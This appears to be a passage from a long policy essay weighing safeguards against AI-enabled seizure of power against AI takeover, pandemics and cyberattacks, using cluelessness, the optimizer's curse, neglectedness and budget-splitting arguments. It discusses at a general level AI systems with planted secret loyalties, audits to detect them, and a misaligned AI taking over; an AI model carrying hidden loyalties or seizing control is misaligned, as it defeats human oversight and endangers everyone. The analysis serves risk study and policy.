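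Walley's rule, maximality, then permits both adopting the package and doing nothing, because neither is better across the whole range. Making the package free wouldn't settle the matter, because it could still cause a loss of 1.1 units. A higher probability of seizure wouldn't settle it either, because when we don't know whether a measure helps or harms, a higher probability increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit. At 10%, the possible result runs from a loss of 5 units to a gain of 11.

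Andreas Mogensen applies this rule to charity in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). He argues that an agent who wants to do as much good as possible needn't prefer buying malaria nets to paying for a sick child's day out. Either donation might very slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even that could outweigh all the direct benefits. He says that aiming directly at the long-term future doesn't avoid the problem, because there is little good evidence that campaigns about dangers such as AI achieve their ultimate aims. But he doesn't insist that the rule is correct. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, though he says he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

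Anthony DiGiovanni goes further. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that we can't compare the overall value of different strategies, because many of their possible consequences haven't occurred to us and we picture others only vaguely. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that a better-informed version of ourselves would expect its total consequences to be better.
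2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is in fact that coarse, for any pair of actions.

He concludes that a concern for everyone's welfare, across all of space and time, never justifies preferring one action to another.

The obvious reply is to assume that the unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect usually changes our view of the effects still undiscovered, so they were never precisely balanced. Another reply is that our judgements are at least slightly better than chance. He doubts that we have evidence for this on such a vast scale, since our judgements may depend on which possibilities we happened to find interesting. Even if we were right 52% of the time, that wouldn't be enough in the running example, which requires 59%.

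### How much of this should affect a government?

A government can avoid the most extreme form of the problem by judging safeguards on their foreseeable effects. It answers to its citizens for what happens over the coming years and decades, while DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns all consequences everywhere. He accepts that people can make good choices on a smaller scale if they understand how a strategy works and have seen it succeed in similar circumstances. Divided authority and whistleblower protection come fairly close to that standard. Audits for secret loyalties don't yet come close, since nobody has shown that they can detect loyalties hidden by a skilled team.

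People can't give this reply if they support a heavy restriction because a seizure could ruin humanity's future for millions of years. They also have to consider the restriction's distant side effects. Counting the far future makes the loss from a seizure much larger, but it also means counting the effects that are hardest to predict.

Greaves observes that governments face complex cluelessness when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes, and that most people accept the need for some arbitrary judgement in such cases. She doesn't claim that this solves the philosophical problem. But it suggests that cluelessness isn't a special reason to reject safeguards against seizure, because deploying AI in the army without them also has uncertain long-term effects.

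When choosing between safeguards, it helps to ask what new power each would create and who would hold it. Cluelessness also gives no help with this choice. A licensing office that can shut down any company gives its head great power, while a rule that AI systems must refuse to plant secret loyalties gives nobody any. Measures that create no new power can still fail, but a power-seeker would find them harder to exploit.

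Reversible measures are also safer. Suppose the government could detect a backfire and cancel the light package a quarter of the way through its life, incurring only a quarter of the harm and cost. With a 2.8% risk of seizure, the required confidence would fall from 59% to about 26%. This is probably too optimistic, because nobody could observe the risk rising from 2.8% to 3.3%. The government would have to look for indirect signs, such as officials using inspections to punish political opponents. Some harms also can't be undone, such as the publication of a method for hiding a loyalty.

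Another difficulty is that a safeguard anyone can easily cancel is useless against the person it restrains. Hadshar warns that people in authority might remove protections that become inconvenient. A good compromise is to let a legislature repeal a measure after open debate but not let a president or chief executive suspend it alone. An expiry date could backfire if a leader needed only to block renewal to end the safeguard.

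### Which safeguards survive?

Whistleblower protection is the safeguard least likely to make matters worse, provided that employees can report to several independent bodies. It gives those bodies information but no control over AI systems, and a government that captured one body would still have to deal with the others. The rule against planting secret loyalties in AI systems is also unlikely to backfire, for similar reasons, as is publishing general information about the abilities of a company's internal models.

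By slowing the spread of AI, security may leave more power with the companies that already lead, although 80,000 Hours expects this to matter less than the protection it gives against tampering by insiders. That seems right if the controls also bind the company's leaders, but controls that restrict everyone except the chief executive could make a seizure easier.

Audits for hidden loyalties should probably go ahead on a modest scale, with the results shared among several institutions and the methods for hiding loyalties kept confidential. Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditors' work, so more than one team should see the details. Requiring AI to obey the law in general is a less secure safeguard, because it helps a ruler who can change the law or appoint the people who interpret it.

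Oversight that reports only to a president may not reduce the risk of seizure overall, and neither may merging all AI development into one project. The danger each might create is about as plausible as the danger it is meant to prevent. Supporters would need evidence about the particular design, not just a high estimate of the probability of seizure. Keeping fully autonomous systems out of the armed forces is less likely to help a plotter, because soldiers could still refuse orders, and its main drawback is still its cost.

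## Is it arbitrary to rank seizure above other AI risks?

Even a safeguard against seizure that is worth its cost and unlikely to backfire may be the wrong choice, because the same money might do more good against AI takeover, an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on power grids and banks. Skilled people are also scarce, so auditors who look for secret loyalties have less time to check for other dangers. Miles Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, points out that there aren't enough qualified auditors to check hundreds of AI companies for every kind of danger.

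Someone can accept the expected-value argument and still refuse to give seizure priority. The argument shows that an unknown probability doesn't justify ignoring a risk. But the probabilities of the other risks are unknown too, so it supports addressing all of them but not ranking one above the rest. Anyone who cites seizure's wide prior as the reason to rank it first must have picked it for some other reason, perhaps because it was the risk they were studying.

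### Other risks have wide priors too

Probability estimates vary even more for AI takeover than for seizure. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI to estimate the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of almost four million. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Superforecasters he consulted in 2023 gave a median estimate of 0.3%, and their combined forecast rose to 1% after they debated it as a team.

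Pandemics have a better record to draw on, since a major one arrives every few decades. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* reports that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a pandemic cutting the world's population by a tenth before 2100 at about 14%. That figure combines natural and engineered pandemics, so estimating the engineered risk still requires guessing how much biotechnology adds to the natural rate, just as estimating the risk of seizure requires guessing how much AI adds to the rate of coups. Cyberattacks happen every day, but one as bad as these disasters would be unprecedented, and small attacks are a poor guide to its likelihood.

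Suppose AI takeover would be just as bad as seizure and has the same four possible probabilities as seizure in the running example (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%), with equal weights. Seizure is more likely than takeover in six of the sixteen possible pairs of values, less likely in six, and equally likely in four. Both risks average 2.8%, and a light package against either would save the same amount.

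Both risks depend on how capable AI becomes, so they probably rise and fall together, and Davidson gave them about the same figure. Counting all sixteen pairs equally ignores this connection and treats the risks as unrelated. But the connection doesn't help us rank them, because news of fast AI progress would raise our estimates of both.

Changing a single weight breaks the tie. If seizure's 10% value gets a tenth of the weight instead of a quarter, and the other three values share the rest, the average falls to 1.3%, less than half of what it was, and takeover ranks first. The same change to takeover's 10% value would put seizure first. No available evidence settles whether a tenth or a quarter is right, since the weight mostly reflects how much someone trusts one set of past cases over another.

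Ranking risks by their average probability also tends to put the least-studied ones higher. Suppose researchers narrowed the probability of takeover down to either 0.1% or 1%, each equally likely. The geometric mean would still be 0.3%, the same as for seizure, but the ordinary average would drop to 0.55%. Seizure would then look five times as likely as takeover, purely because people knew less about it. The ordinary average is still the right one for choosing between actions, but its effect on rankings should worry anyone who finds seizure at the top.

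This objection matters only when the same auditors, researchers or parliamentary hours could go to just one of the two risks. An average of 1.3% is still above the 0.5% threshold for the light package against seizure, and a government that can afford packages against both risks should buy both without ranking them.

### The optimizer's curse

The option that comes first in a ranking has probably been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than estimated, because an option is more likely to come first when its estimate is too high. In one simple case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85.

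Errors in estimates of AI risks are far larger, since people disagree by powers of ten. If five equally serious risks each had a true probability of 0.5%, and each estimate had an independent error of one order of magnitude, a typical set of estimates would look like the one in the table.

| Place in the ranking | Typical estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Second | 1.6% | 0.5% |
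| Third | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fourth | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| Fifth | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The five risks are identical, each with a true probability of 0.5%, but the highest estimate is 7.3%. That is about fifteen times the true probability and about two hundred times the lowest estimate. The light package only breaks even at 0.5%, yet an estimate of 7.3% would seem to justify the heavy restriction.

The exaggeration is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulation results in 2007, but this pattern remained. A risk a thousand times as likely as its rivals would nearly always come first without help from a lucky error. Errors that affect every estimate alike also exaggerate the top risk less. Someone who overestimates the speed of AI progress will overestimate the risks of both takeover and seizure, which leaves the comparison between them roughly intact. If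 half the variance of the errors is common to all five risks, the top one looks about seven times too likely instead of fifteen.

The remedy is the kind of correction Karnofsky recommended for charity estimates, which Smith and Winkler describe as disciplined skepticism. They used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This method treats the options as one family and uses the scatter of their estimates to judge how much they really differ. Suppose five AI risks have estimates of 10%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 1%. The standard deviation of these estimates is about 0.4 of an order of magnitude. Independent errors of a full order of magnitude would usually produce more scatter than that even if the risks were all equal, so the analysis would pull the five estimates close to 2.7% and give the ranking very little weight.

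If the estimates are all equally rough, correcting them moves them closer together but doesn't change their order. The order can change when one estimate is rougher than another. Suppose we start from 0.1% for both risks, with a spread of one order of magnitude, and then see estimates of 10% for seizure and 5% for takeover. If the seizure estimate has an error of two orders of magnitude and the takeover estimate an error of one, the corrected averages are 1.9% for seizure and 2.6% for takeover, so takeover now ranks first. Seizure estimates may well be rougher in practice, because they come from a handful of people, while takeover estimates come from surveys of thousands of AI researchers and from detailed models.

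The curse doesn't favour takeover in particular, though. Someone who puts takeover first on rough estimates has the same reason to expect disappointment.

### Counting people instead of guessing probabilities

Neglectedness could be a better basis for ranking, because it is easier to count the people working on a problem than to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, not all of them full time. For AI takeover, it estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, drawing on a 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff at AI safety organisations. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be an undercount, since the count leaves out groups that don't describe their work as AI safety, and estimates that a few thousand people work on all the major AI risks together. These numbers are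 all still small, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

To rank the risks by headcount, we need to know how quickly returns diminish as a field grows, since early recruits usually take the best opportunities. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, and 80,000 Hours uses it to compare AI risk with global health. Every doubling of the workforce then does the same amount of good, so going from 30 people to 60 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If N people already work on a problem, one more adds an amount proportional to 1/N. With 30 people on seizure and 1,000 on takeover, an extra person does about 33 times as much good on seizure, provided that the two risks are otherwise alike.

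An advantage that large would matter more than the dispute about weights. Suppose we remove 10% from the list of values for seizure but keep it for takeover. The average probability is then 0.37% for seizure and 2.8% for takeover, so seizure is seven and a half times less likely. The extra person would still do more than four times as much good working on seizure as on takeover.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumed curve. If benefits grow with the square root of the workforce, the advantage is √33, or about 6, and removing the 10% value puts takeover ahead. The logarithmic curve is also least believable for very small fields, because it implies that the first few recruits achieve an enormous amount, when they might spend years finding out what to work on. 80,000 Hours says that nobody yet knows what works against power concentration, because so few people have tried anything,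 and that there aren't many jobs in the area. So small a field may offer many easy opportunities, or people may have stayed out because they looked and found little they could do.

It is also hard to decide who counts as working to prevent a seizure of power. Many judges, journalists, officials and academics work to keep power from becoming concentrated, though few of them think about AI. The field is large and old if it includes a constitutional court that can stop a president from commanding an army of robots, but tiny if it includes only specialists in AI-enabled coups. Such choices can matter a lot, as they do for pandemics. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spent around $130 billion in 2024 on preventing and reducing disease outbreaks, but probably less than $100 million on the work that seems most useful against the worst engineered diseases. Neglectedness therefore has its own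 reference class problem, although people can at least inspect the budgets and argue about what belongs in them.

Much of the work on takeover may also help against seizure. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people do work that is equally useful against both, such as auditing models for hidden goals. The number working against seizure is then 130, and the advantage for someone whose work helps with only one of the risks falls from 33 to about 8. The advantage would also shrink as more people chose to work on seizure. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic AI risks in 2022, so a field can more than triple within three years. If the group working on seizure grew from 30 to 330, its advantage would fall to about 3 even without overlap.

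### Would a human dictator be better or worse than a misaligned AI?

The running example gives seizure and takeover the same loss, but one could be much worse than the other. The usual argument that takeover is worse is that even a selfish human dictator presumably wants some people to exist and values some of the things that other people value. A misaligned AI might value none of them, and 80,000 Hours says the result could be "a void in place of what could’ve been a flourishing civilisation". Takeover could also involve human extinction, which few dictators would want.

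80,000 Hours adds some reasons why life under extremely concentrated power might be tolerable. AI could make the world so rich that a ruler could let everyone live well while giving up little. Dictators torture dissidents partly to protect themselves, so one who could never lose power would have less reason to do it. The ruler might also be a well-meaning person who took power reluctantly to stop others from building unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments particularly compelling. The last seems the weakest, because people willing to break a country's rules to rule it are probably less well-meaning than most.

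On the other side, a vengeful or fanatical ruler might want people to suffer, whereas an AI indifferent to people might destroy them because they were in its way but would have no reason to pursue cruelty for its own sake. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years, without AI. People who think some lives are worse than none could consider a regime like that, with no prospect of ending, worse than extinction. And some writers don't regard AI takeover as a loss, because they see AI systems as worthy successors to humanity. 80,000 Hours rejects this view, arguing that humanity shouldn't hand over the future by accident.

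Permanence matters most to people who care about future generations. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. For people alive today, the second is only about 1% worse, but it also prevents every later generation from existing. Takeover would probably be permanent, because people would have no way to regain control from far more capable systems. Seizure could also be permanent, because an AI-run government could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after their death, and strikes would be useless against an economy that doesn't need workers. A regime that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

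But most possible seizures don't go that far. A general who took one medium-sized country would still have neighbours and rivals with their own AI. Since "seizure" covers everything from that to permanent rule over the world, the average seizure is probably much less bad than the average takeover, even if the worst seizures are as bad or worse.

None of this reasoning is very secure. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post introducing the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar says she is persuaded most by common sense and a dislike of "the feel of a universe with one single dominant actor", which she calls very woolly. She also mentions "galaxy-brained" arguments on each side, such as the idea that any dictator would reflect on morality and end up pursuing the good anyway. So even a specialist who thinks power concentration is among the world's worst problems can't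 say precisely how bad it would be.

Suppose one seizure in five is as bad as a takeover and the rest are a tenth as bad. The average seizure is then 28% as bad as a takeover (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28). The table applies this adjustment on top of the earlier ones.

| Assumption added | Value of one more person on seizure, compared with takeover |
|---|---|
| The risks are alike, with equal workforces | 1 |
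| 30 people work on seizure and 1,000 on takeover | 33 |
| 100 of the 1,000 also help against seizure | 7.7 |
| The average seizure is 28% as bad as a takeover | 2.2 |
| Seizure's 10% value gets a tenth of the weight | 1.0 |

The exact tie at the end is a coincidence, and other reasonable guesses would give 10 or a tenth. But the table shows how fragile the neglectedness argument is, since a few plausible adjustments are enough to remove its large initial advantage.

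### How much can anyone do about each risk?

The table assumes that the two risks are equally tractable, meaning that the same relative increase in effort would remove the same share of each. We have little basis for that assumption. If work on takeover were three times as effective as work on seizure, takeover would rank higher in the first row and the last two. With that ratio reversed, seizure would rank higher in every row.

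Preventing extreme concentration of power is in almost everyone's interest, as 80,000 Hours notes, including most people who are powerful now and could lose out to a rival. But the few who stand to gain may be able to block or remove the safeguards. There is more technical research on preventing AI takeover, and its supporters can list dozens of methods for shaping and monitoring what AI systems do. Yet most of the researchers in a large 2023 survey thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI, and some people think nobody can solve it without stopping AI development.

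Engineered pandemics may be the most tractable of these risks, so someone who thinks tractability should settle the ranking could reasonably put them above both takeover and seizure. 80,000 Hours calls the problem unusually solvable and describes several measures against it. Laboratories could regularly sequence waste water and flag anything that was growing exponentially. Governments could stockpile better masks for essential workers, and ultraviolet lights could sterilise the air in buildings. Each measure works against new diseases, and engineers can test it now.

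Multiplying more guesses together also makes the optimizer's curse worse. If we score five equally pressing problems on scale, neglectedness and tractability, and each score has an independent error of one order of magnitude, the combined error is about 1.7 orders of magnitude. The top problem then looks about a hundred times as pressing as it is. Headcounts measure neglectedness more accurately than that, which is a good reason to use them, but the combined score will still be inaccurate because nobody can measure scale or tractability well. 80,000 Hours also observes that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be somewhat harder to solve, so a high score for neglectedness should slightly lower our guess about tractability.

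### How do people who set priorities rank these risks?

80,000 Hours ranks global problems for people choosing a career. It puts loss of control of advanced AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, and calls the three "nearly tied". Cyberattack isn't in the top three. Concentration of power is a wider category than seizure. 80,000 Hours bases the ranking on scale, neglectedness and solvability, along with a strong concern for future generations. It says it is pretty sure the exact order is wrong in at least some ways.

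80,000 Hours puts AI takeover at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems, but the order is not firmly settled. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and said that working on them might be even more important than working on takeover, because the area was so neglected. It also said that the problem might turn out to be less pressing than it seemed, or might add little if people dealt adequately with the other problems on the list.

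The list ranks problems by the value of one more person working on them, so a near tie already accounts for how many people work on each. If returns are logarithmic, a problem with 1,000 people can tie with one that has 30 only if its scale and solvability together are about 33 times as great. Someone who thinks the difference is much smaller should either rank concentration of power first or doubt that returns diminish so quickly. A shortage of useful jobs might also explain the tie.

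Brundage ranks the risks more coarsely, in broad groups. He thinks governments wasted 2025 and can now hope, at best, to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that slower AI progress would have allowed. He therefore thinks they should concentrate on barely avoiding the worst outcomes. His three examples are an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions, a rogue AI takeover, and stable global totalitarianism. He doesn't rank these against each other, but he places them above other very bad outcomes, such as terrorist attacks that kill thousands or millions and AI-enabled totalitarianism that lasts for decades in at least a few countries.

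On this scheme, a seizure of power could fall into either group, depending on how much of the world it covers and how long it lasts. A safeguard that mainly prevents a coup in one country would get less attention than one that prevents permanent rule over every country. This distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply, because a seizure of the country with the most advanced AI could be the first step towards permanent global rule.

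Broad groups are more reliable than exact rankings when estimates may be off by one or two orders of magnitude. Rough estimates of severity are enough to separate an outcome that kills billions from one that kills thousands, since the two differ by about six orders of magnitude, but not to separate takeover from global totalitarianism. Expected loss also depends on probability, and Brundage gives no probabilities. A much more likely disaster in the less severe group could deserve more effort than a remote one in the more severe group.

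His advice on audits also avoids some of the need to choose between risks, because the same audit could reduce more than one of the worst ones. He would rather make sure that the seventh most capable AI company has dealt with the biggest risks than extend weaker checks to the seventieth. He adds that safety and security audits can help prevent extreme concentration of power by bringing outsiders into decisions that a few people would otherwise make alone.

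### Choosing without a ranking

Some options can't be ranked even though they matter a great deal. They aren't tied, because making one of two tied options slightly better would settle the choice. Suppose a government can buy a light package against seizure or one against takeover, and knows only that each risk is between 0.01% and 10%. Either package might prevent an expected loss of anywhere from 0.02 to 20 units. Cutting the cost of the seizure package from 1 unit to 0.9 wouldn't settle the choice, because takeover could still be a thousand times as likely as seizure. Under Levi's rule for imprecise probabilities, the government may choose either package.

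Prioritizing seizure risk in this situation would be permissible, and it needn't be arbitrary. People usually call a choice arbitrary when there is no reason for it. A doctor who goes into cancer research can give excellent reasons without proving that cancer matters more than heart disease. Someone who studies secret loyalties can likewise point to the size of the possible harm, how few people work on it, and their own skills. 80,000 Hours gives a lot of weight to the last of these reasons, and thinks a person could have a hundred times the impact in work that suits them better.

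This reply works well for individuals, but less well for governments. A doctor can choose what to work on based on talent or interest, whereas a government spends other people's money and owes them reasons they can accept. It can say that protecting the constitution is a traditional duty of the state, or that it already has agencies able to do the work. But it can't honestly tell citizens who fear AI takeover more than seizure that the evidence justifies ranking seizure first.

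Anyone who gives this reply also gives up the claim that seizure deserves to rank above the other risks. If one government may prioritize seizure on these grounds, another may equally prioritize takeover or pandemics. People who want everyone to treat seizure as the top priority need a stronger argument, and the most promising one is still neglectedness. They would have to show that a few dozen more people could do useful work now, ideally by pointing to projects that are ready to start but have no one to work on them.

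As 80,000 Hours says, people who won't compare problems still prioritise some over others, only with less thought. They may then choose what is convenient. Chief executives and presidents control many of the budgets for safeguards, and they may find it easier to fund those against AI takeover, which often restrain AI systems, than those against seizure, which restrain the executives and presidents themselves. A company that spends heavily on preventing takeover and nothing on preventing its own leaders from seizing power may have made a permissible choice, but outsiders have good reason to ask whether those leaders made it.

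## How should effort be divided while the ranking stays unsettled?

A government that can't tell whether seizure of power or AI takeover deserves more effort can work on both and postpone its most expensive decisions until it knows more. But splitting a budget sometimes wastes all of it, and postponing a decision helps only if a useful warning arrives before the seizure.

### Splitting a budget

Suppose a government controls all spending on seizure and takeover, and returns are logarithmic. Let S be the good done by each doubling of spending on seizure, and T the good done by each doubling of spending on takeover. If a share x of the budget goes to seizure, an extra dollar does good in proportion to S/x when spent on seizure and T/(1 − x) when spent on takeover. The best split makes these equal, which gives

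x = S / (S + T)

The best share of the budget for work on seizure is therefore that work's share of the total value. If it is worth a tenth as much as work on takeover, it should get 1/11 of the money, or 9%. If it is worth ten times as much, it should get 91%.

An even split is a good hedge between these extremes. Whichever extreme is right, an even split does as much good as the best split would with about two-thirds of the budget. Spending 91% on the wrong risk does only as much good as the best split would with 15% of the budget.

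The even split also has the smallest maximum regret if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, but they might not be. If everyone agrees on the value of work on takeover and disputes only the value of work on seizure, neglecting seizure is the worse mistake, because more is at stake overall if the high estimate is right. Maximum regret is then smallest when seizure gets 74% of the effort.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that minimax regret favours splitting even when returns don't diminish. He considers a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and a second treatment to the rest. If the second might beat the first by at most A, and the first might beat the second by at most B, the second's share should be A/(A + B). Suppose a whole budget would save between 0.02 and 20 units if spent on safeguards against seizure,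 and between 2 and 8 if spent on pandemics. The safeguards might be better by up to 18 units or worse by up to about 8, so they get 18/26, or 69%, of the budget. A sceptic could reasonably object that they get the larger share mainly because their value is less certain.

The best split applies to total effort, including the money and time other people have already spent on both risks. With about 30 people working on seizure and 1,000 on takeover, even someone who thinks seizure deserves a tenth as much effort should want 70 more people on seizure before anyone else joins the work on takeover. But if 100 of the 1,000 already do work that helps equally against both, then 130 people are working on seizure, and this person should want no more for now.

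### How fast do returns diminish?

Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns are common in fields with many different problems, because some problems take far more resources to solve than others and people tend to take the best opportunities first. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially. He warns that the pattern doesn't hold in very new and very mature fields. One study he cites found that returns in young fields grow with the square root of the resources invested, and work on AI-enabled seizure of power is a young field.

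Funders use different curves too. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, but has modelled GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve. Each time spending doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by 23% on the flatter curve and by half on the logarithmic one. The table shows the best share of effort to spend on preventing a seizure of power under each assumption.

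| Returns | Seizure worth a tenth as much | Seizure worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 9% | 91% |
| Square root | 1% | 99% |
| Curve used for GiveWell | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| No diminishing returns | 0% | 100% |

The more slowly returns diminish, the more it matters which risk deserves priority. If they don't diminish at all, anyone who trusts their average estimates should put all their effort into the risk that ranks first on those estimates.

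### When is splitting a mistake?

Fixed start-up costs can make an even split the worst choice. If a laboratory for auditing AI systems needs 60% of the budget before it can open, splitting the budget evenly between two such laboratories means neither opens.

Small donors also have little reason to split their gifts. *The one charity theorem* proves that a gift too small to change the value of the next dollar should almost always go to a single recipient. Landsburg (1997) made the same case for ordinary charitable giving in *Giving your all*. A $1,000 gift to a field that receives $4 million raises its funding by 0.025%, so the last dollar of the gift does practically as much good as the first. A donor who wants society's budget split more evenly should likewise give everything to the side that has too little.

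Large funders are in a different position because their grants can use up the best opportunities. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply to large funders and not to typical individuals. Open Philanthropy says that when it allocates money, it has to choose between "worldviews", or sets of beliefs that are highly debatable and perhaps impossible to evaluate. Choosing between work on seizure and work on takeover is similar.

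Sometimes two kinds of work achieve little without each other. *When causes multiply* recommends dividing money between them according to how much a given percentage increase in each would improve the result. This recommendation hardly affects the choice between preventing seizure and preventing takeover. If each has a 2.8% probability and they are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 94.5%, almost the same as the 94.4% we get by subtracting both risks from 100%. But the recommendation matters a great deal within a programme against seizure, because finding a secret loyalty achieves nothing if nobody has the authority to act on it.

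### What is it worth to learn more first?

In the running example, perfect information is worth 4.4 units. About 4.0 of these come from the 10% case, in which the government would switch from the light package to the heavy restriction and save 16 units. The rest comes from skipping the light package in the two safest cases. Better evidence is therefore worth very little to a government that would never adopt the heavy restriction.

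Real evidence won't reveal the exact probability. Suppose a warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the true probability is 10%, and a 10% chance if it is lower. If the sign appears, the average probability rises from 2.8% to 7.4%, which is above the 6% threshold for the heavy restriction. If it doesn't, the average falls to 1.0% and the light package remains best. Watching for this sign is worth 1.5 units.

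False alarms can eliminate that value. If the sign had a 20% chance of appearing in the safer cases, its appearance would raise the average only to 5.9%. The government would keep the light package whether or not the sign appeared, so it would gain nothing by watching for it.

Information can also have a value for people who won't assign probabilities to the possibilities. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures that value by how much the information reduces the largest regret. The light package's largest regret is 16 units, and perfect information would reduce it to zero, so the information would be worth 16 units. If the government could blend the light package with the heavy restriction, its largest regret without the information would be about 10 units, so the information would be worth about 10.

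### How can evidence help if the prior is irreducible?

Even if nobody can narrow the spread of estimates before the first decision is due, others can be made later. A government can adopt the light package now and collect evidence before deciding on the heavy restriction.

Evidence from realistic exercises could bring sceptics' estimates much closer to Davidson's, even if the two sides never agreed on a historical reference class. Sceptics give low estimates largely because they think a plotter would need many human accomplices. If the exercises showed that AI systems would do the accomplices' work, sceptics would have to raise their estimates a lot, whether they had based them on corporate crime or on coups. Davidson's 10% already allows for this possibility, so it would rise less.

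This suggests a staged plan, in which a government takes modest measures now and commits to more demanding ones if specified signs appear. IFP proposes something similar for automated AI research. Companies and governments would agree on thresholds for severe risk. If one were crossed, researchers and computing power would shift towards safety work or towards applying existing AI more widely. IFP notes that people disagree about slowing AI research partly because they make different predictions about how far automation can go. Someone who thinks AI will never reach a threshold gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only beyond it.

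The same reasoning works in the running example. Someone sure that the probability of seizure is 0.01% would expect replacing the light package with the heavy restriction today to waste about 24 units. A trigger with a 10% false-alarm rate would cut the expected waste to 2.4 units. That is still more than the light package costs, so a sceptic has good reason to insist on a precise trigger.

### Radical optionality

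The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. Their argument concerns AI in general, and has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
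2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what dangers they will create, or how best to respond.
3. A technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The fourth premise explains why they don't simply recommend waiting. An agency can't recruit scarce experts or set up secure ways to share information in the middle of an emergency. The second premise explains why they don't recommend detailed rules now. Their cautionary example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. It tried to regulate home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

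Many of Winter and Bullock's measures would make more information available. Companies would publish general facts about their models and report sensitive ones privately to a federal agency, and auditors would later check the reports. They estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want stronger whistleblower protection. They point out that California's SB 53 gives its special protection only to employees whose job involves catastrophic risks, so an ordinary engineer who happened to discover a secret loyalty might not qualify.

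Other measures would increase the government's ability to act. It would test models, set security standards, and hire more experts than it currently needs, perhaps with a reserve corps of outsiders for emergencies. Congress would avoid blocking state AI laws before deciding on a federal approach. Rules would also be easy to update, since measures such as training cost can quickly become outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

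The approach is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money and political effort on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worthwhile, given the importance of the other 5%. This goes too far, because the value of information is limited. The limit is 4.4 units in the running example, and there would still be one for the whole transition to advanced AI, though the stakes are far larger. Money also can't quickly create skilled staff, whom governments already struggle to hire.

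Winter and Bullock answer several objections. One is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version for AI Frontiers, compares this to giving the government a hammer and hoping it won't imagine nails. They concede the danger, but reply that reporting rules and expert staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They tell people who think companies can govern themselves that even the leading proposals for private regulation need a competent government office to license the regulators.

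The objection most relevant to seizure of power is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this risk. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to abuse powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Yet they admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. They suggest letting officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders in tests. This could limit a president as well as an agency, if someone other than the president ran the tests.

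One reader of Bullock's article objected that the plan depends on expert agencies that politicians can't easily control. In June 2026, the reader said, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Another reader thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the option, a question Winter and Bullock leave largely open.

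### Which signs could serve as triggers?

A useful trigger should appear before anyone can seize power, and people who disagree about AI should be able to agree on whether it has appeared. The table lists three candidates and costly measures that each might start.

| Sign | Latest reading | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research with little human direction | Rising, but mostly measured by the companies themselves | Outside approval of major training runs |
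| A few people have AI far more capable than anyone else's | Companies needn't disclose the gap | Access for legislators and independent auditors |
| Armed units can act without a person able to refuse | No public count seems to exist | Limits on fully autonomous forces |

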